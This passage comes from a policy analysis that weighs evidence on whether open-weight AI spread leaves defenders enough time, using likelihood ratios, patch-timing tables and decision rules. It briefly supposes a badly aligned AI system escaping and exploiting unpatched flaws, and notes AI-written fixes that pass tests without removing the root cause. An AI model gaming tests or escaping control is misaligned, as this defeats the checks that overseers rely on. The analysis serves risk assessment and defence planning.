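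- **The lag stays short.** The reviewer thinks this 80 per cent likely if the path is viable and 40 per cent likely if it is not, so the ratio is 2. Epoch AI's average lag of four months is a reading of this kind.
- **Maintainers have fixed a low share of known flaws.** This is 30 per cent likely if the path is viable and 75 per cent likely if it is not, a ratio of 0.4.
- **The top two developers' share of compute is rising.** This is 35 per cent likely against 70, a ratio of 0.5.

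| Step | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Short lag | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Few flaws fixed | 0.4 | 0.34 | 26% |
| Rising compute share | 0.5 | 0.17 | 15% |

Suppose the reviewer also notices that followers replicate new capabilities quickly, and gives that another likelihood ratio of 2. The odds double to 0.34 and the probability rises to about 26 per cent, which cancels the effect of the compute reading.

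That is double counting, because multiplying ratios is valid only if each reading adds information beyond those already counted, and developers with a short lag nearly always replicate quickly. The reviewer should instead estimate how likely fast replication is given that the lag is already short. If the estimate is 95 per cent on a viable path and 90 per cent otherwise, the ratio is 1.06 and the probability stays at about 15 per cent. A reviewer who can't estimate these figures should count only one signpost from each group that shares a cause.

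A similar mistake is possible when several institutions measure the same model. CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Their agreement makes the lag more certain, but both results describe the same fact about one model.

The ratios are so uncertain that a single figure would be misleading. If the ratio could be 1.3 to 2.5 for the lag, 0.3 to 0.6 for the fixes and 0.4 to 0.8 for the compute share, the result could be anywhere from 6 to 34 per cent. The exercise is still useful because two people who disagree can find out which ratio they see differently.

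### Whether software defences arrive in time

The timing inequality needs no such judgements about likelihood. A defence holds if the defence time D is shorter than the open-weight lag L plus the time A that attackers need to use the capability.

For hacking, AISI's range for L is four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 near the top of that range. Fasano and colleagues give a similar figure for the jump that began with Mythos Preview, writing in September that models with comparable skill had arrived five months later. The match was incomplete. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, so the window may still be open for some skills.

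A is now close to zero for some attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox release, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours.

D has three parts. Finding flaws takes perhaps a month, judging by the speed of Glasswing's partners. Writing a fix takes from two weeks, the average for flaws that maintainers fixed early, to three months, the time that finders traditionally allow. Installing it took a median of 87 days according to Moody's, while Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CPO Magazine. The 43-day figure may make defenders look faster than they are because, according to Eclypsium, a security vendor, the same report found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38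 per cent.

A median describes the point when half the machines are safe. If machines install fixes at a constant rate, reaching 90 per cent takes 3.3 times as long. In months, the ranges are:

| Machines protected | Find | Fix | Install | Defence time | Compared with a window of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, fast case | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1 to 4 months early |
| Half, slow case | 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 3 months late to just in time |
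| 90%, fast case | 1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 2 months late to 1 month early |
| 90%, slow case | 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6 to 10 months late |

So the typical organisation has a fair chance of being ready, but most of the slowest ones, probably including many small hospitals, do not. Real results are likely to be worse, because the table assumes that defenders find every important flaw in the first month and that the last machines are no slower than the rest.

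The table also shows that effort would help most in speeding up installation. Cutting the median installation time from 87 days to 43 would save nearly five months in the slow case, while instant fixes would save at most three. Defenders also can't rely on AI for instant fixes yet. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. Both models had low rates of full repair and often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are a small sample.

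The inequality gives a clearer answer for attacks on published fixes. The attacker already has the model, so L is zero and A is under two days. Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly, so D can be a week or more. That gap was long enough for Ament and colleagues to attack all six Firefox releases they tested, though attacks on the newest ones also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on computation. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which shortens D without new technology.

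### Whether biological defences arrive in time

In biology, the preparation window helps only the defences that people can set up in advance. Vaccine development starts with the outbreak, however long the window was.

DNA screening can start early. The American policy needs 11 months to take full force. Binding rules covering 60 per cent of providers by the end of 2028, the example mark for an opening path, are about 25 months away. D is therefore 11 to 25 months. The only published lag is rough, since The Next Web puts GLM-5.2 "a few months" behind on biology tasks. Taking that as three to six months, screening arrives in time only if

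A > D − L, which is between 11 − 6 = 5 months and 25 − 3 = 22 months

Nobody has measured A, the time an attacker with a capable open-weight model would need. The trial in which AI gave novices little overall help towards making a virus suggests that A was long for untrained people in mid-2025. It doesn't show how long A would be for a trained virologist with a 2026 model.

The starting date is also doubtful. In 2025, companies already could not rule out that their models gave novices meaningful help. If the dangerous capability dates from then, open-weight models may have caught up with it already, L is used up, and attackers would have to take 11 to 25 months from now. The entry for biology is therefore "unknown", with that range beside it. The most useful response would be to repeat the novice trial every year with current models and a group of trained biologists.

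### When signposts disagree

Some signposts only seem to conflict. The lag figures cover the second half of 2026, while Moody's installation data end in February, so defenders may have sped up since then. Reviewers should check dates and definitions before concluding that two signposts conflict.

One disagreement remains after the check, which is that capability is spreading fast while safety practice and defences are spreading slowly. Averaging these into a "mixed" reading would be wrong, because a distributed path needs several capable actors, shared safe practice and timely defences at the same time. Suppose the reviewer gives these conditions probabilities of 90, 40 and 30 per cent. The path can't be more likely than its least likely condition, 30 per cent, and if the three are independent, its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. In that case, raising the probability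 of several capable actors to 100 per cent would add about one percentage point, while doubling the probability of timely defences would add about 11.

This pattern resembles the third of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, in which superintelligence is possible, copying is easy and China is racing. They conclude that a single national champion would provide little security in that world because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. They would focus on resilience, and they think a restraint agreement with China might be more achievable than in their other worlds because both sides would see the danger. Fast spread with weak defences is therefore evidence against the distributed path, but it is poor evidence for a single project.

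Reviewers will find the pattern more or less alarming depending on what they fear. Someone mainly afraid of concentrated power might give the short lag a ratio of 3, the low share of fixed flaws 0.9, and the rising compute share 0.5, and so move from 30 per cent to 37. Someone mainly afraid of misuse might give the same readings ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and 1, and move from 30 per cent to 8. These numbers are illustrative too. The first reviewer is answering whether power will stay spread out, and the second whether people can live safely with its spread, so a review should record both answers.

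ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reads the evidence in the first way. It objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American hacking models, when nobody can predict who will be attacked next. It argues that building defences on open models may be the only realistic option for most states and companies for now. The argument is strong for defenders who aren't on the approved lists, but weaker for a clinic that has nobody to run an open model and whose attackers can download the same one.

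Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI systems should give most weight to safety practice and to how agents behave in use, since each careless developer adds another chance for a badly aligned system to escape. A short lag counts against the path if followers reach dangerous capabilities with weaker safeguards. Slow patching also matters, because an escaped system could exploit the same unfixed flaws as a criminal could.

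### From readings to choices

A probability helps only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a foundation is choosing between compute grants for smaller developers, which do good only if the distributed path is viable, and work on a treaty, which does good only if it is not. Let a be the good done by the next grant if the path is viable, and b the good done by the same money spent on the treaty if it isn't. The grant is the better choice if

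p × a > (1 − p) × b, that is, if p > b/(a + b)

If treaty work does a third as much good, because treaties are hard to achieve, the break-even point is 25 per cent. At 15 per cent the money should go to the treaty. Counting one fact twice raises the estimate to 26 per cent, which would send the money to the grants instead. The rule applies to the next unit of money. Each addition usually does less good as a project grows, so a foundation near the break-even point should fund both.

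Other choices depend more on which signpost moved than on the overall probability:

| Pattern of readings | Choice | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes reach slow organisations after open-weight models reach attackers | Fund defences, starting with installation | Easy |
| A frontier model makes a large jump in a dangerous skill | Delay open release until defenders have caught up | Easy, since publishing later stays possible |
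| The top users' share of compute keeps rising | Support access to compute for other developers, universities and testers | Fairly easy |
| Defence time for a mass-casualty threat exceeds any plausible lag | Shift effort towards a treaty | Depends on the treaty's terms |
| The leader's point gap widens for a year and replication slows | Prepare public oversight for a possible single project | Hard |
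| Readings conflict, or the probability is near break-even | Prepare for both | Easy |

Funding defences is the safest choice because it helps whichever route the world takes. Sullivan and Feldman recommend looking for policies like this, and for ones governments can reverse if a different world becomes more likely.

A delay to open release should be as long as the shortfall, D − L − A. On the figures above, protecting 90 per cent of machines requires a delay of between zero and nine and a half months. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would cover only a couple of browser updates.

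Longer delays hurt defenders who don't have access, so verified defenders should be able to register for it quickly. Grants that help new developers get compute should require safety tests, because funding developers who skip them would improve one signpost while making another worse.

The choice between a treaty and a single project depends heavily on replication time. If followers copy quickly, a single project can't keep its lead, which leaves defences and treaties. If copying is slow and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a mobilisation like the Manhattan Project, and they consider a mutual restraint agreement possible but fragile. Anyone who values distributed power would then want rules in place before such a project starts, such as outside inspection and a legal limit on its use against domestic opponents.

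Preparing for both a treaty and a distributed path can take little extra work. Methods for verifying what large data centres are doing would support a treaty, and on the distributed path they would provide evidence of whether anyone has a hidden lead.

### Acting before a threshold

Waiting until a signpost is reached is reasonable if a late response can still repair the damage. An open release can't be undone, because nobody can recall the weights. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs points out in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that developers also can't add safeguards later to copies people have already downloaded. An actor's escape from all outside control, or the release of an engineered virus, would also be irreversible.

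An example with invented units shows why this favours acting early. Suppose a new open-weight model has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100. Publishing it immediately carries an expected harm of 10. Testing it with defenders for three months means 2 in lost benefits but prevents four-fifths of the harm, so the total expected loss from waiting is 2 + 2 = 4. Waiting is better even though no signpost has tripped and the model is probably harmless. If the chance of harm is below 2.5 per cent, publishing immediately is better, because the harm prevented by testing would be smaller than the lost benefits.

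The same reasoning can justify endless delay, since somebody can always name another risk worth testing for. The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse, because if only a few companies hold the best models for years, other developers may lose the staff and customers they need to compete again. A precautionary delay should therefore have an end date, and whoever wants to extend it should have to produce new evidence.

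Inspections take time to design, which is another reason to act early. A government that wants a treaty in 2029 cannot wait until the last signpost is reached to start designing them.

### How a review fails

**Thresholds move afterwards.** In autumn 2026 Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Weeks later, in what people called "Black October", a rush of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab. On 30 October he largely stood by his view, but conceded that he should have defined "fine", which now had to include an expensive upheaval in the software industry. His opponents had been no more precise. Wiblin, whom he quotes, warned in April of "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model, without saying what would count as one. Without a threshold, neither side can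 clearly lose the argument. Lambert did reprint his original paragraph in full so that readers could judge the change, and a review should do the same with its old thresholds. Better still, both sides could have agreed in April on a number, such as how many hospitals would have to divert patients because of AI-assisted attacks within six months of an open release.

**Indicators lag behind events.** Verizon's 2026 figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, ending more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a reviewer in December 2026 could not use them to judge how defenders had coped with Mythos. If the window is four to seven months long, data more than seven months old cannot show whether defences kept up during the latest window. The reviewer should use such figures as a baseline and pair them with faster data, such as weekly internet scans.

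**Figures become targets.** If a government pays software projects for each flaw they fix, the easiest response is to accept AI-written fixes in bulk. Mierczuk and colleagues found that such fixes sometimes passed the tests without removing the root cause, so the share of "fixed" flaws could rise without making attacks any harder. To guard against this, an outside team could try to exploit a random sample of the repaired flaws each quarter, and the reviewer would multiply the reported share by the proportion of sampled repairs that held.

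**A hidden lead doesn't show up in public figures.** Laboratories have unreleased models, so a short public lag is weaker evidence of a viable path than it seems. The worked update assumed that a short lag was 80 per cent likely if the path was viable and 40 per cent likely if it was not. Suppose that half of the non-viable cases are due to a hidden lead, and that the public lag looks short in 80 per cent of those. A short lag is then 60 per cent likely across all non-viable cases, the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, and the final probability of a viable path drops from 15 to 10 per cent.

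**A single jump can make a trend estimate out of date.** AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. A plan based on the November estimate would have been out of date within six months.

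Whether this was a break in the trend is disputed. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that forecasters in early 2025 predicted a score of 87 per cent on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80 and Mythos got 93, only slightly above the forecast. But a test with a maximum score understates improvements near the top. Going from 80 to 93 per cent cuts failures by nearly two-thirds, from 20 in a hundred to 7. The test also measures software engineering, so it is weak evidence of how long an attack a model can sustain.

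Reviewers can prepare for the next jump without settling that dispute. One workable rule is to hold an extra review within two weeks whenever a new model beats the forecast for a dangerous skill by more than a year's expected progress. Open-weight developers may need only four months to catch up, and waiting for the end-of-quarter review could use up most of that time.
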